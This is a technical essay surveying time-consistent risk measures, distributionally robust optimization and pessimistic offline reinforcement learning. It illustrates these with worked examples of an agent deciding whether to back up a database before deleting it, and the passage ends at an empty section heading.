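In *Time and Dynamic Consistency of Risk Averse Stochastic Programs*, Shapiro and Pichler (2016) credit Richard Bellman, the founder of dynamic programming, with the principle that an agent should not need to change its policy after the first stage. They call the principle rather vague because it doesn't specify which criterion the agent should use at later stages. Designers have specified this criterion in several ways.

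### Nesting one-step risks

One way is to build the risk of a long plan out of risks that each look only one step ahead. For costs Z₀, Z₁, …, Z_N at successive steps, the nested risk is

Z₀ + ρ₀(Z₁ + ρ₁(Z₂ + … + ρ_{N−1}(Z_N) … )).

The agent works backwards from the final step. It replaces the last uncertain cost with its risk, treats that number as a cost at the step before, and repeats. Riedel and others developed such recursions for coherent measures in the early 2000s. In *Risk-Averse Dynamic Programming for Markov Decision Processes*, Ruszczyński (2010) turned them into algorithms for agents and proved that, under weak assumptions, every time-consistent risk measure can be written as such a recursion. The best action then depends only on the current state, as it does for an agent that minimises expected cost.

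Under nested CVaR at 2/3, the plan above has a risk of 0 because tomorrow's risk is 0 in both states. Nested CVaR can also be far more cautious than ordinary CVaR. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2022) gives a two-step example in which CVaR at 50% is 3 and nested CVaR is 4, the worst possible cost.

The gap can be much larger. Suppose the company loses 500 only if a safeguard fails and then a second, independent one fails too, each with probability 5%. The chance of the loss is 0.25%, and the CVaR of the total at q = 5% is (0.0025 × 500)/0.05 = 25. Nested CVaR gives 500. Once the first safeguard has failed, the company loses 500 in all of the worst 5% of cases, so the risk at that point is 500. Today there is a 5% chance of reaching that point, so today's risk is also 500. The nested risk would be 500 with only one safeguard, so adding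 the second doesn't lower the risk the agent calculates.

If the agent learned about both failures in the same step, nested CVaR would be 25. An engineer can therefore make a robot much more cautious without changing q, by having it reassess its situation ten times a second instead of once. Nesting lets the adversary multiply probabilities by up to 1/q at every step, so with q = 5%, ten steps allow a factor of 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion.

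*Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures*, by Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian, reports that managers felt nested measures could be "overly conservative". The paper shows that nesting the same measure does not always raise the measured risk, and in the plan above nesting lowers it. It also shows that computing how far a nested measure can depart from the original is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast on all large problems. A designer therefore can't easily correct for the compounding by choosing a milder q at each step. Majumdar and Pavone still recommend nesting for robots, but concede that the result is harder to interpret than the risk of the total cost. I think the safeguard example is a stronger objection than theirs, because engineers rely on layers of independent protection.

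### Keeping to the first plan

A designer can instead choose the whole policy using today's CVaR and have the agent follow it, even where optimizing tomorrow's CVaR would lead to a different action. This policy is difficult to compute because dynamic programming finds the best action in each state regardless of how the agent got there, but here the right action in A depends on the possibility that the agent might have ended up in B. The usual remedy is to add a number to the state that summarizes the relevant history.

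Bäuerle and Ott proposed one such method in 2011, based on the formula that gives CVaR as the minimum over m of m + E[max(Z − m, 0)]/q. For a fixed m, the agent only has to minimise the expected amount by which its total cost exceeds m. This is an ordinary expected-cost problem as long as the state records how much of the budget m remains. The designer then searches for the best m, which is 0 in the example. The gamble in A has an expected overrun of 3.33 and the payment has an overrun of 1, so the agent pays, as planned.

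The agent's attitude to risk now changes as it uses up its budget. Suppose it reaches the database with 20 units left. Immediate deletion has an expected overrun of 0.01 × 480 = 4.8, while the backup never uses more than 20 units and so has no overrun. The agent therefore makes the backup. If earlier jobs have used up the budget, every further unit is overrun, so the agent compares the plain averages, which are 5.99 for immediate deletion and 8.24 for the backup, and deletes at once. By then the total is certain to fall among the bad cases, and CVaR averages only those cases. This is consistent with the original plan, but few companies would want an agent to stop guarding against disaster because earlier jobs had used up its budget.

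In 2015, Chow, Tamar and colleagues proposed a different number, the risk level that still applies. They interpret CVaR as robustness to errors in the agent's model, with a budget that limits the total error over the whole run. The adversary can multiply the probability of each step by some factor, but the product of these factors along any one path can be at most 1/q. With q = 5%, it can make the double safeguard failure at most 20 times as likely overall, which gives the figure of 25. Nesting instead allows a factor of 20 for each safeguard. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions in Markov Decision Processes* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) also describes 1/q as a perturbation budget.

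If the adversary multiplies the probability of a state by ξ, the level in that state becomes q × ξ. When the agent plans to gamble, today's adversary halves the probability of A, so the level in A falls from 2/3 to 1/3. CVaR at 1/3 in A is 10, and 1/4 × 10 = 2.5, the right answer. The level always lies between 0 and 1, while a running total can grow without limit, so this method looked much easier to compute. Many researchers built on it, including a group working on motion planning for automated vehicles.

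Eight years later, *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) showed that the method works for evaluating a fixed policy but can fail when the agent uses it to choose one. The adversary's best response depends on the policy, so the agent has to commit to an action in A first. The algorithm instead lets the agent choose after seeing the level. At level 1/3 the agent would pay, and at level 1 it would gamble, because the gamble's average cost is −3.33. Because the algorithm assumes the agent can choose a different action for each level, it reports a risk of 5/11, about 0.45, although no policy has a risk below 0.75.

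In Hau and colleagues' counterexample, which uses rewards, the algorithm returns a value of 4 when the best achievable value is 0. This error is dangerous because it makes the plan look safer than it is, and dividing the risk levels more finely doesn't help. Hau and colleagues also found that a published decomposition of entropic value at risk fails even for a fixed policy, while one for VaR works both for a fixed policy and for choosing policies. Godbout and Durand later constructed a decision process in which no single policy based on the risk level is optimal for every starting q, and they advise training a separate policy for each level of caution. These problems don't affect methods that track the running cost.

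### The entropic measure

The entropic measure needs neither nesting nor a budget. Write ρ₁ for (1/θ) log E[exp(θZ) | what the agent knows tomorrow]. Then exp(θρ₁) is just the conditional average of exp(θZ), and averaging it over tomorrow's states gives E[exp(θZ)]. So

ρ₀(ρ₁(Z)) = ρ₀(Z).

The nested risk and the risk of the total are the same number. At θ = 0.1, the gamble in A has a risk of about 1.41. The agent prefers to pay 1 when it is in A, and it also plans today to pay. Ordinary dynamic programming works, with

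v(s) = the minimum over actions of c + (1/θ) log E[exp(θv(s′))],

where c is the cost of the step and s′ the next state.

Discounting complicates this. *RASR* (Hau, Petrik and colleagues, 2022) shows that if an agent discounts later losses by a factor γ per step, its risk aversion has to fall from θ at the start to θγᵗ at step t. With γ = 0.99, its risk aversion after 500 steps is less than 1% of its starting value. The agent is still following its original plan, which counts a loss of 500 at that step as only about 3.3. But if an engineer restarts the agent every morning with the original θ, it may reject the previous day's plan. Designers of long-running agents should probably avoid discounting rare disasters in this way.

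Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, proved that the entropic family has no rivals. In their setting costs are bounded, and fresh, continuous randomness arrives at every step. The risk measure at each step is monotone, gives a cost of zero a risk of zero, and is translation invariant for any amount the agent already knows. They add three conditions:

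- Law invariance, required only of today's risk ρ₀.
- Time consistency: ρ₀(Z) = ρ₀(ρₜ(Z)) for every later step t.
- Relevance: a cost that may be positive and is otherwise zero has a risk above zero.

A measure meets all of these exactly when it is

ρₜ(Z) = (1/θ) log E[exp(θZ) | what the agent knows at step t]

for a single θ. The expected cost is the limit as θ goes to 0, and the worst case is the limit as θ goes to infinity. Negative values of θ also qualify, so the conditions do not even exclude an agent that likes risk. Requiring convexity removes those values and makes the relevance condition redundant. Requiring coherence leaves only the expected cost and the worst case.

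The proof starts from a coin toss with a loss of ε or −ε. For some θ, the entropic measure assigns this toss the same risk as the original measure. Time consistency extends this equality to a long series of tosses, with any rule for when to stop. A well-chosen stopping rule can make the total loss follow almost any distribution approximately, and by law invariance the risk depends only on that distribution. As ε shrinks, the two measures must therefore assign the same risk everywhere.

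The table shows what each choice gives up, using the loss of 500 behind one or two safeguards.

| Measure | One safeguard | Two in turn | Law invariant | Time consistent | Coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 25 | 1.25 | yes | yes | yes |
| CVaR of the total, q = 5% | 500 | 25 | yes | no | yes |
| Nested CVaR, q = 5% | 500 | 500 | no | yes | yes |
| Entropic, θ = 0.01 | about 212 | about 31 | yes | yes | no |
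| Worst case | 500 | 500 | yes | yes | yes |

A designer who wants caution somewhere between the average and the worst case therefore has to drop a property. Without coherence, θ depends on the unit of cost, and pooling many independent risks doesn't lower their total measured risk. Dropping translation invariance doesn't add many options either. Kupper and Schachermayer show that, with strict monotonicity and some continuity, each remaining measure gives the sure amount that an expected-utility maximiser would find as good as the uncertain outcome. So a law-invariant agent that stays consistent over time ends up close to the standard theory that Savage defended.

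An agent that keeps both coherence and law invariance has to commit to a plan. Hau and colleagues make this practical for entropic value at risk, which is the lowest value, over all θ, of the entropic measure plus log(1/q)/θ. They solve the entropic problem for many values of θ and choose the best resulting policy, which the agent must then follow.

Law invariance seems the least harmful property to give up, since it made the agent treat the company's two databases alike. The entropic measure has the same weakness when the agent holds beliefs over several models. Hau and colleagues prove that if the true model is drawn afresh at each step, an agent that applies the measure to both chance and model error acts as if the average model were certainly right. Nested CVaR gives up law invariance but doesn't fix this weakness, because the risk it assigns depends on when the agent learns things, not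 on how good its evidence is.

### Which sets stay consistent

For a coherent measure, time consistency becomes a condition on the risk envelope, which Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (2002) call stability by pasting in *Coherent Multiperiod Risk Measurement*. A new distribution can be built by taking the first-step probabilities from one distribution in the envelope and the later probabilities from others, with a separate choice for each state that can follow the first step. The envelope must contain every distribution built this way. This condition holds exactly when the agent gets the same risk by working backwards one step at a time as by taking the worst case over whole distributions.

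In their example, two fair coin tosses give four outcomes (HH, HT, TH, TT) with probability 1/4 each. The set for CVaR at q = 3/4 contains every distribution that gives no outcome a probability above 1/3, including (0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0). If the first toss stays fair and the second toss takes its conditional probabilities from the first of these distributions after heads and from the second after tails, the result is (0, 1/2, 1/2, 0). Two outcomes now exceed 1/3, so the combined distribution is outside the set and the set is not stable.

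The economists Epstein and Schneider named the same condition rectangularity. Iyengar, and separately Nilim and El Ghaoui, brought it into Markov decision processes in the mid-2000s. There it means that the uncertainty about each state and action is separate from the rest. The adversary picks the worst transition probabilities for each pair independently, and the agent solves

v(s) = the minimum over actions a of the maximum over P in U(s, a) of c(s, a) + E_P[v(s′)],

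where U(s, a) is the set of plausible probabilities for the next state. Rigter notes that this is efficient when the sets are convex, whereas without rectangularity the problem no longer splits into steps.

Adding all the pasted distributions makes any envelope rectangular, but it also makes the agent more cautious. Iancu and colleagues show that the resulting risk measure is the lowest coherent, time-consistent one that never understates the original risk. For the gamble in state A, one distribution in today's envelope gives A its highest probability, 3/4, and another makes a cost of 10 certain if A occurs. Pasting the two together raises today's risk from 2.5 to 7.5.

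Rectangularity can also stop an agent from learning. If all clean-ups share an unknown disaster rate between 0.5% and 2%, a thousand clean-ups without a disaster are good evidence that the rate is near the bottom of that range. But if the agent uses the same range at every step, the adversary can choose a new rate each time, so the agent still allows for 2% on the next clean-up. Rectangularity permits ranges that narrow with experience, but the designer has to supply a rule for narrowing them.

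### When learning widens the range

New information can make an agent with a set of distributions less certain, whatever the information turns out to be. Statisticians call this dilation. An example that Chow and Pavone use to illustrate time inconsistency also shows dilation. A process goes up or down twice, and each move is up with the same probability p, which is either 0.4 or 0.6. The cost is 100 if the two moves differ and 0 otherwise. Today the probability that they differ is 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48 under both values of p, so the agent knows it exactly and the risk is 48. After seeing the first move, up or down, the agent only knows that the probability lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the risk is 60.

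If someone offers to take over the cost tomorrow for a fixed fee of 50, the agent will accept, although today it values the risk at 48 and prefers to keep it. While that offer stands, the agent would therefore pay up to 2 to avoid seeing the first move. Making the set rectangular removes the reversal, because today's highest risk is then a weighted average of tomorrow's highest risks. But it also raises today's risk to 60 and discards the agent's exact knowledge of the 0.48.

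The effect can be extreme for an agent that reads messages from strangers. Suppose the agent knows that deleting the database immediately has a 1% chance of disaster, and that, like Ben, it dislikes only ambiguity. It would delete, at a risk of 5.99. An unfamiliar program then reports either "safe" or "danger", and the agent doesn't know how often the program is right. If the program is always wrong, "safe" means certain disaster, and if it is always right, "danger" means certain disaster. After either report, the probability of disaster could therefore be anything from 0 to 1, which gives deletion a risk of 500, so the agent makes the backup whichever report it receives.

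With a rectangular set the agent is consistent, but only because deletion already has a risk of 500 before the report arrives. The agent can no longer rely on what it knew from its records, just because an unreliable program exists. An agent that commits to its first plan does better. The report may be worthless, so no way of using it guarantees an expected cost below 5.99, and the best plan is to ignore the report and delete. The infra-Bayesian update aims to keep this kind of commitment by attaching to each distribution an offset that accounts for the possible costs under observations that did not occur.

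## Where does the set of distributions come from?

The agent in the last example allowed for any accuracy from 0 to 1 because it had no data about the unfamiliar program. An agent with data can defend a narrower range. Distributionally robust optimization, or DRO, is the branch of operations research that studies how to choose such ranges and act on them. The designer states a set U of probability distributions, called the ambiguity set, and the agent picks the plan x that achieves

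the minimum over x of the maximum over Q in U of E_Q[Z_x],

where Z_x is the cost of plan x. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the approach to Herbert Scarf, who asked in 1958 how much stock a newsvendor should order if only the mean and variance of demand are known. They place it between stochastic programming, which minimises the expected cost under a single distribution, and robust optimization, which takes the worst case over a set of parameter values and uses no probabilities.

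If the set is the same for every plan, the worst expected cost is a coherent risk measure, by the easy direction of the dual theorem. Rockafellar adds that each coherent risk measure corresponds to exactly one closed convex set. DRO therefore adds no new decision rule to the theory of coherent risk. But the axioms only guarantee that some set exists, while a designer using DRO starts by choosing the set and has to explain why it contains those distributions and no others.

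One reason to use a set of distributions is the optimizer's curse. Suppose an agent compares 1,000 plans that all have a true expected cost of 10, and its estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The plan that looks best will have an estimated cost of about 6.8, because the agent picks the plan whose cost it has underestimated most. With a million plans, the figure is about 5.1. An agent that searches more widely therefore underestimates the cost of its chosen plan by more, even if each estimate is unbiased.

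### Sets with known moments

Early DRO used the set of all distributions with given moments, which are summary figures such as the mean and variance. This guards against mistakes about the shape of the distribution. *Distributionally Robust Optimization Under Moment Uncertainty with Application to Data-Driven Problems* (Delage and Ye, 2010) also allows for errors in the moments, by using the samples to build a confidence region for the mean and covariance that narrows as samples accumulate.

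More data improves the estimates of the mean and standard deviation, but a moment set still includes every distribution that matches them. Suppose restoring a server takes 10 hours on average with a standard deviation of 2, and customers lose service if it takes 16 hours or more. Under a bell curve, the chance of that is about 0.13%. But a distribution that gives 16 hours a probability of 10% and 9⅓ hours a probability of 90% has the same mean and standard deviation, so the agent has to allow for a 10% chance, even after a million restorations that all took 15 hours or less. Kuhn and colleagues call the statistical guarantees of moment sets relatively weak for this reason. Even a designer who knew the moments exactly would not find the plan that is best under the true distribution.

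### Balls around the data

A designer can instead start from the recorded frequencies and include every distribution close to them. Ben-Tal, den Hertog and colleagues (2011), in *Robust Solutions of Optimization Problems Affected by Uncertain Probabilities*, ask three things of such a set: it should agree with the data, have a statistical meaning, and leave a problem that a computer can solve. They measure closeness with a φ-divergence,

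D(Q, P) = Σ pᵢ φ(qᵢ/pᵢ),

where φ is a convex function with φ(1) = 0. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is one example. If there are m possible outcomes and n records, the ball of radius

φ″(1)/(2n) × (the 95% quantile of a chi-squared distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom)

contains the true probabilities about 95% of the time when n is large. These sets guard against sampling error, the risk that the records happen to be unrepresentative.

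For small balls the worst case has a simple form, which Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, derive for φ(t) = ½(t − 1)² and a radius of ρ/n. Let the recorded costs be z₁, …, zₙ, with average z̄ and standard deviation s. The adversary changes the weight on record i from 1/n to 1/n + uᵢ. The changes must sum to zero, and the radius requires Σuᵢ² ≤ 2ρ/n². The expected cost then rises by Σuᵢ(zᵢ − z̄). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this is at most the square root of Σuᵢ² times the square root of Σ(zᵢ − z̄)², so

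worst expected cost ≤ z̄ + s√(2ρ/n).

The two sides are equal if the adversary can make each uᵢ proportional to zᵢ − z̄ without giving any record a negative weight. Other smooth divergences give nearly the same answer when the ball is small, since every such φ is close to a multiple of (t − 1)² near t = 1.

Ranking controllers by mean cost plus a multiple of the standard deviation made a robot prefer one with costs of 2, 2, 3 or 4 to one with costs of 1, 2, 3 or 4. The ball avoids that mistake because it forbids negative weights. With a multiple of 1, the worst expected costs over the matching ball are 3.577 for the better controller and 3.579 for the worse one, so the robot narrowly makes the right choice. Duchi and Namkoong also had a computational reason to prefer the ball, because minimising the mean plus the standard deviation is generally a non-convex problem, while the worst case over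 the ball is convex whenever the original cost is.

The company's records of 200 clean-ups include two disasters. With two outcomes, the chi-squared quantile is 3.84, so the worst expected cost is z̄ + 1.96s/√n, the upper end of the usual 95% confidence interval for an average. The table assumes that the company has as many records of backups as of clean-ups, and that the observed rates of disaster and of failed backups stay at 1% and 2%.

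| Records of each plan | Highest disaster rate allowed | Delete at once | Back up, then delete | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.38% | 12.87 | 8.47 | back up |
| 1,000 | 1.62% | 9.07 | 8.34 | back up |
| 10,000 | 1.20% | 6.96 | 8.27 | delete |

The agent switches at about 1,750 records. CVaR with a fixed q could not produce this switch, since it puts the risk of immediate deletion at 100.8 in every row. The agent is now cautious only about its estimate. Once the estimate is good, as in the last row, it accepts a one-in-a-hundred chance of disaster just as an expected-cost agent would, and the company might not be happy with that.

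#### The true distribution can lie outside the set

Ben-Tal and colleagues' radius grows with the number of outcomes because the set has to cover the whole list of probabilities at once. If the agent distinguishes 101 outcomes instead of two, the quantile is about 124, and the risk of deletion with 200 records rises from 12.9 to about 45, even if the recorded costs are the same.

An agent that only needs a bound on cost can use a smaller set of distributions. Kuhn and colleagues report Lam's result that, for large n, one degree of freedom is enough for a correct confidence interval for the cost of the best plan. Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2021) obtain similar intervals from a family of DRO problems. Duchi and Namkoong prove that, for bounded costs, the true expected cost of the chosen plan exceeds the worst-case expected cost over their ball by at most C₂ρ/n, with probability at least 1 −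 C₁e^(−ρ). The constants depend on the costs and on the range of plans. The ρ needed to reduce the chance of failure to δ grows only with log(1/δ).

Yet if the uncertain quantity is continuous, like a temperature, their ball never contains the true distribution, because it includes only distributions over the values already recorded. So a guarantee can be valid even if the agent doesn't believe the worlds in the set are possible. The set can simply be a way to add a margin of the right size, which weakens the case for reading a risk envelope as a description of the agent's doubts.

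### Events that the data do not contain

*Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015) takes the set to be a ball, meaning all distributions within a chosen Wasserstein distance of the empirical distribution. If a distribution is a pile of sand, this distance is the least work needed to reshape it into another pile, where work is the amount of sand times the distance it is moved. The ball can therefore include distributions that give probability to unrecorded outcomes, and it guards against both sampling error and small errors in the recorded values.

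Suppose a clean-up has two possible outcomes, normal (loss 1) and disaster (loss 500), and that 100 clean-ups of a new system have all been normal. The reference distribution gives disaster a probability of zero. Every distribution in a Kullback–Leibler ball around it, whatever the radius, does the same, so the risk of deletion is 1. The entropic measure gives the same result. With a Wasserstein ball of radius 0.02, the risk depends on the distance between the two outcomes. If the distance is 1, the adversary can move 2% of the probability to disaster, and the risk is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 500 = 10.98, which is enough to make the agent back up first. If the distance is 10, the adversary can move only 0.2%, the risk is about 2, and the agent deletes. The designer therefore has to choose this distance, and the 100 normal clean-ups provide no information about what it should be.

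Some divergences avoid this blind spot. Under Ben-Tal and colleagues' convention for outcomes with no records, the Hellinger distance, the variation distance and the Burg entropy (the Kullback–Leibler divergence with its arguments swapped) all let the adversary put weight on an unseen outcome. With 100 clean records, their 95% radius for the Burg entropy allows a disaster rate of up to 1.9%, which gives a risk of about 10.5. This approach needs no distance between outcomes, but the radius is a large-sample approximation and is too small here. If the true disaster rate is just above 1.9%, 100 normal clean-ups in a row happen about 15% of the time, and the set then excludes the true distribution.

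None of these sets covers the payroll failure, which is still missing from the agent's list of outcomes.

Wasserstein balls do offer a guarantee that covers the optimizer's curse. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn assume that extreme values are sufficiently rare, and set the radius for large n to

ε = (log(c₁/β)/(c₂n))^(1/max(d, 2)),

where d is the number of uncertain quantities (a slightly different formula applies when d = 2) and c₁ and c₂ are constants. The ball then contains the true distribution with probability at least 1 − β. Whenever it does, the true expected cost of every plan is at most its worst case over the ball, and this includes whichever plan the agent selected, however many it searched through.

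With ten uncertain quantities, the radius shrinks like n^(−1/10), so halving it takes 1,024 times as much data. If the loss grows with the square of the uncertain quantity, the worst-case expected loss is infinite for every positive radius ε. The adversary can move a probability of ε/r to a distance r, which adds εr to the expected loss, and r has no upper limit.

### Sets too large to act on

If the set is certain to contain the true distribution, planning for the worst case in it may rule out every useful action. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (Akella, Dixit and colleagues, 2024) describes a rescue robot in a collapsed building that may find no path through the rubble if it considers the worst case everywhere.

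This kind of caution can also perpetuate itself. Suppose the company has only 100 records, one of them a disaster, and cannot make backups. The risk of deletion is then 15.7, slightly more than the cost of 15 for leaving the database alone. The agent therefore leaves it alone, collects no new records, and faces the same set of distributions next time, although about 20 more clean-ups at the same disaster rate would have brought the risk below 15. As Kuhn and colleagues note, exploration algorithms often judge each action by the best distribution in the set instead of the worst. The agent could also collect data by running clean-ups on a disposable copy, which would not endanger the real database, if the copy is realistic enough.

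The excess grows with the number of steps, because rectangularity lets the adversary choose the worst case at each step independently. Deleting ten databases, each with its own 200 records and two disasters, has an estimated cost of 59.9, but taking the worst case for each database separately raises this to 128.7. Ten independent estimates are very unlikely to all be too low by that much. A 95% margin for the total is only √10 times the margin for one database, which gives 81.7. Rigter describes several ways to limit the adversary. One, known as "lightning does not strike twice", limits how many steps can deviate from the estimate; with a limit of two, the figure here is 73.7. Another replaces the rectangular set with a list of complete models, so that errors at different steps can be linked, though this generally rules out dynamic programming. A third compares a plan's cost in each model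 with the best achievable cost in that model and minimises the largest gap, so that a model in which every plan does badly no longer dominates the choice. All of these assume something about how errors combine. If the ten sets of records share a flaw, such as a log that omits half the disasters, the errors are all in the same direction. The true disaster rate is then about 2% and the ten deletions cost about 110 on average, which exceeds both 81.7 and 73.7 and is covered only by the 128.7 from ten separate worst cases.

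Kuhn and colleagues summarise theoretical guidance from Blanchet and Shapiro on how fast a set should shrink as the sample size n grows. They compare the shrinkage with sampling error, which falls in proportion to 1/√n. A set that shrinks faster than this soon stops affecting the decision, while one that shrinks more slowly comes to dominate it. Duchi and Namkoong's ball adds a margin that falls at exactly the 1/√n rate.

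That still leaves the constant, where practice departs from the theorems. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn warn that their own formula gives over-conservative plans, partly because its constants are loose and partly because the cost bound can hold even when the ball doesn't contain the true distribution. They advise choosing the radius by resampling the data or by cross-validation, in which the agent plans using some of the records and checks the plans on the rest. This works well for ordinary variation but is close to useless for rare disasters. If a disaster happens once in 10,000 clean-ups, 200 records have a 98% chance of containing none, and the radius that does best on the held-out records will probably be close to zero.

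### Weighing possible models of the world

Designers can also avoid choosing a set by specifying a probability distribution over models and applying a risk measure to it. Queeney and Benosman (2023) did this for simulated robots in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent averages over chance within each model of how the world responds to its actions, but it is risk-averse about which model is right. It handles this uncertainty about models with a coherent distortion measure, from the family that Majumdar and Pavone recommend. Queeney and Benosman prove that the method is equivalent to a DRO problem in which an adversary reweights the models separately at every state and action.

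The method takes little computation because the agent doesn't have to find that adversary's choice. The agent trains in a single simulator and, for each observed move from one state to the next, generates five variants by stretching or shrinking each component of the move by up to 20%. It then ranks the variants from worst to best by how things are expected to go afterwards and takes a weighted average. With the measure used in the main experiments, the weights are about 0.46, 0.23, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.06, in that order.

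Queeney and Benosman tested the method on five tasks in which a simulated cart, walker or four-legged robot had to move as instructed without breaking a safety rule on more than 100 of 1,000 steps. They trained each policy for a million steps and then changed the simulator's physics. The table shows the share of policies that stayed within the safety limit in the altered simulators, along with their reward and safety violations relative to a standard safe-learning algorithm.

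| Training method | Within the limit | Reward | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safe learning | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Plain average over variants | 74% | 1.05 | 0.67 |
| Distortion measure over variants | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| Varied simulators, same kind of change as in the test | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Varied simulators, a different kind of change | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Adversary that interferes during training | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |

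The cautious agent also earned slightly more reward than the standard one, so over-conservatism was not a problem here. But training on variants accounted for 23 of the 29 percentage points gained in safety, and the risk measure added only six. The two rows for varied simulators may be more useful to a designer. Varying the simulator helped a great deal when the designer had guessed what would change and hardly at all otherwise, while the general-purpose variants helped without that guess.

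Queeney and Benosman acknowledge that the protection depends on the user's choice of model distribution and risk measure. They set the size of the variations by hand and deliberately keep it fixed however much data the agent collects. The variations stand for changes that the agent will meet only after training, so more data from the training simulator can't reveal them. A confidence set can't reveal them either, because its guarantee holds only if the future resembles the records.

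## Is pessimism in offline reinforcement learning a risk measure?

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns how to act from a fixed log of past decisions and their results, and cannot try anything new. Researchers use it where experiments would be expensive or dangerous, as in medicine and driving. Theorists often recommend pessimism, which means choosing the policy whose lower estimate of value, given the data, is highest. This literature works with rewards, so its cautious estimates are low, which corresponds to high estimates of the cost Z = −R.

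Suppose the company's log covers two clean-up scripts, with a reward of 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Script A succeeded in 600 of 1,000 runs, and script B in three of four. An agent that compares only the average rewards, 0.60 and 0.75, picks B. But a script that works only half the time has about a 31% chance of succeeding in at least three of four runs, so B's average is weak evidence that it is the better script.

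The optimizer's curse is worse here than for plans with equally reliable estimates. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) point out in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* that an agent may prefer an action only because the log contains few records of it. Suppose one action has a true average reward of 0.5 and 1,000 records. A hundred others have a true average of 0 and one record each, and their rewards have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of their hundred estimates will be about 2.5, so the agent will almost certainly pick one of them over the better action.

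### Subtracting a margin

A pessimistic agent subtracts a margin from each script's recorded success rate, and the margin shrinks as the number of records n grows. With a margin of 1/√n, the resulting estimate is about 0.57 for script A and 0.25 for script B, so the agent picks A. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, a script's recorded success rate exceeds its true rate by 1/√n or more with probability at most e^(−2), about 14%. Designers who want more confidence multiply the margin by a constant greater than 1.

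Jin and colleagues extend this to decisions over H steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step:

1. Set the value of every state after step H to zero, and start with h = H.
2. For each state s and action a, use the log to estimate the reward plus the average value of the next state.
3. Subtract a margin Γ_h(s, a). If the result is below zero, raise it to zero, and if it is above H − h + 1, the most the agent could still earn, lower it to that.
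4. In each state, choose the action with the highest result, and use that result as the state's value.
5. Move back one step and repeat from 2.

Suppose the margins are large enough to cover the estimation errors for all states, actions and steps at once, with probability at least 1 − ξ. Then, with that probability,

V*(s) − V(s) ≤ 2 · Σ_h E*[Γ_h(s_h, a_h)].

The left side is the expected reward the agent loses, starting from s, by following its learned policy instead of the best one. The expectation on the right is taken over the states and actions that the best policy would visit, so the loss depends on how much uncertainty the data leave about them. Poor data about other states and actions do not increase the loss.

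The two scripts show why. Suppose A is truly better. The agent picks the script with the higher lower estimate, and each script's true success rate is at least its lower estimate, so the true rate of the agent's pick is at least A's lower estimate. That estimate is at most two margins below A's true rate, so the agent loses at most 2/√1000, or about 0.06. If B is better, the same argument only shows that the loss is at most 1, which is already guaranteed when rewards lie between 0 and 1. But the agent's pick is still at most about 0.06 worse than A, so the agent loses at most that much more than the gap between the scripts' true rates.

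Jin and colleagues also prove that, when rewards and transitions are linear in known features, no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. They assume that the log comes from the environment where the agent will act, and call this assumption minimal. It fails if a company has upgraded its software since compiling the log.

*Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) uses a margin proportional to H log(HSA/δ)/√n, for S states, A actions and a failure probability of δ. If the logged data contain no record of an action in some state, the formula uses n = 1. The margin is then normally larger than any total reward the agent could earn, so step 3 sets the value to zero. Outcomes with no records don't affect CVaR or the entropic measure, but this agent gives an untried action the lowest possible value.

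It is less well protected against new consequences of familiar actions. After 1,000 normal runs, a margin of 1/√n covers a 3% chance of the worst reward on the scale. If the payroll failure is really a hundred times worse than that reward, the margin covers only a 0.03% chance of it.

### The worst model that fits the log

*Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (Uehara and Sun, 2021) replaces the separate margins with a set of models. A designer supplies candidate models of how the world responds to actions. The agent finds the one that makes the log most probable, and keeps every candidate whose squared total variation distance from it, averaged over the logged states and actions, is small. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models assign to the same event. The agent then chooses the policy with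 the highest worst-case expected reward across the models it kept.

The limit on the squared distance shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so the distance itself shrinks like 1/√n, the same rate as sampling error. With high probability, the agent's loss compared with any other policy π is at most a constant times

√(C_π · log(number of models)/n)/(1 − γ)²,

where γ is the discount factor. The coefficient C_π measures how much larger a model's squared error can be along π's path than in the log. It never exceeds the largest density ratio between the states and actions that π visits and those in the log. The agent therefore does nearly as well as the best policy that the log covers, even if the log does not cover the best policy overall.

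If the log is held fixed, this form of pessimism is a coherent risk measure. The agent ranks each policy by its highest expected loss across the models it has kept, which is the worst-case measure applied to models instead of outcomes. The margins for the two scripts work the same way, because a script's lower estimate is its value under the worst model in which every success rate lies within its margin.

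The rule that turns a log into a decision is not a single risk measure, because it uses a new set for every log and the coherence axioms do not connect these sets. The rule also gives different values to two scripts with the same recorded success rate if one has more records. A law-invariant measure could not do this, but the company needed different values for its two databases.

Uehara and Sun limit the average error over the whole log, so the adversary can't choose the largest error at every step. This avoids some of the excess caution of rectangular sets but makes the best policy harder to compute. They also offer a Bayesian alternative without explicit pessimism, in which the agent improves its policy in one sampled model after another. The Bayesian guarantee holds only on average over the prior, while the original guarantee requires the true model to be in the designer's class.

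### Noise that more data cannot remove

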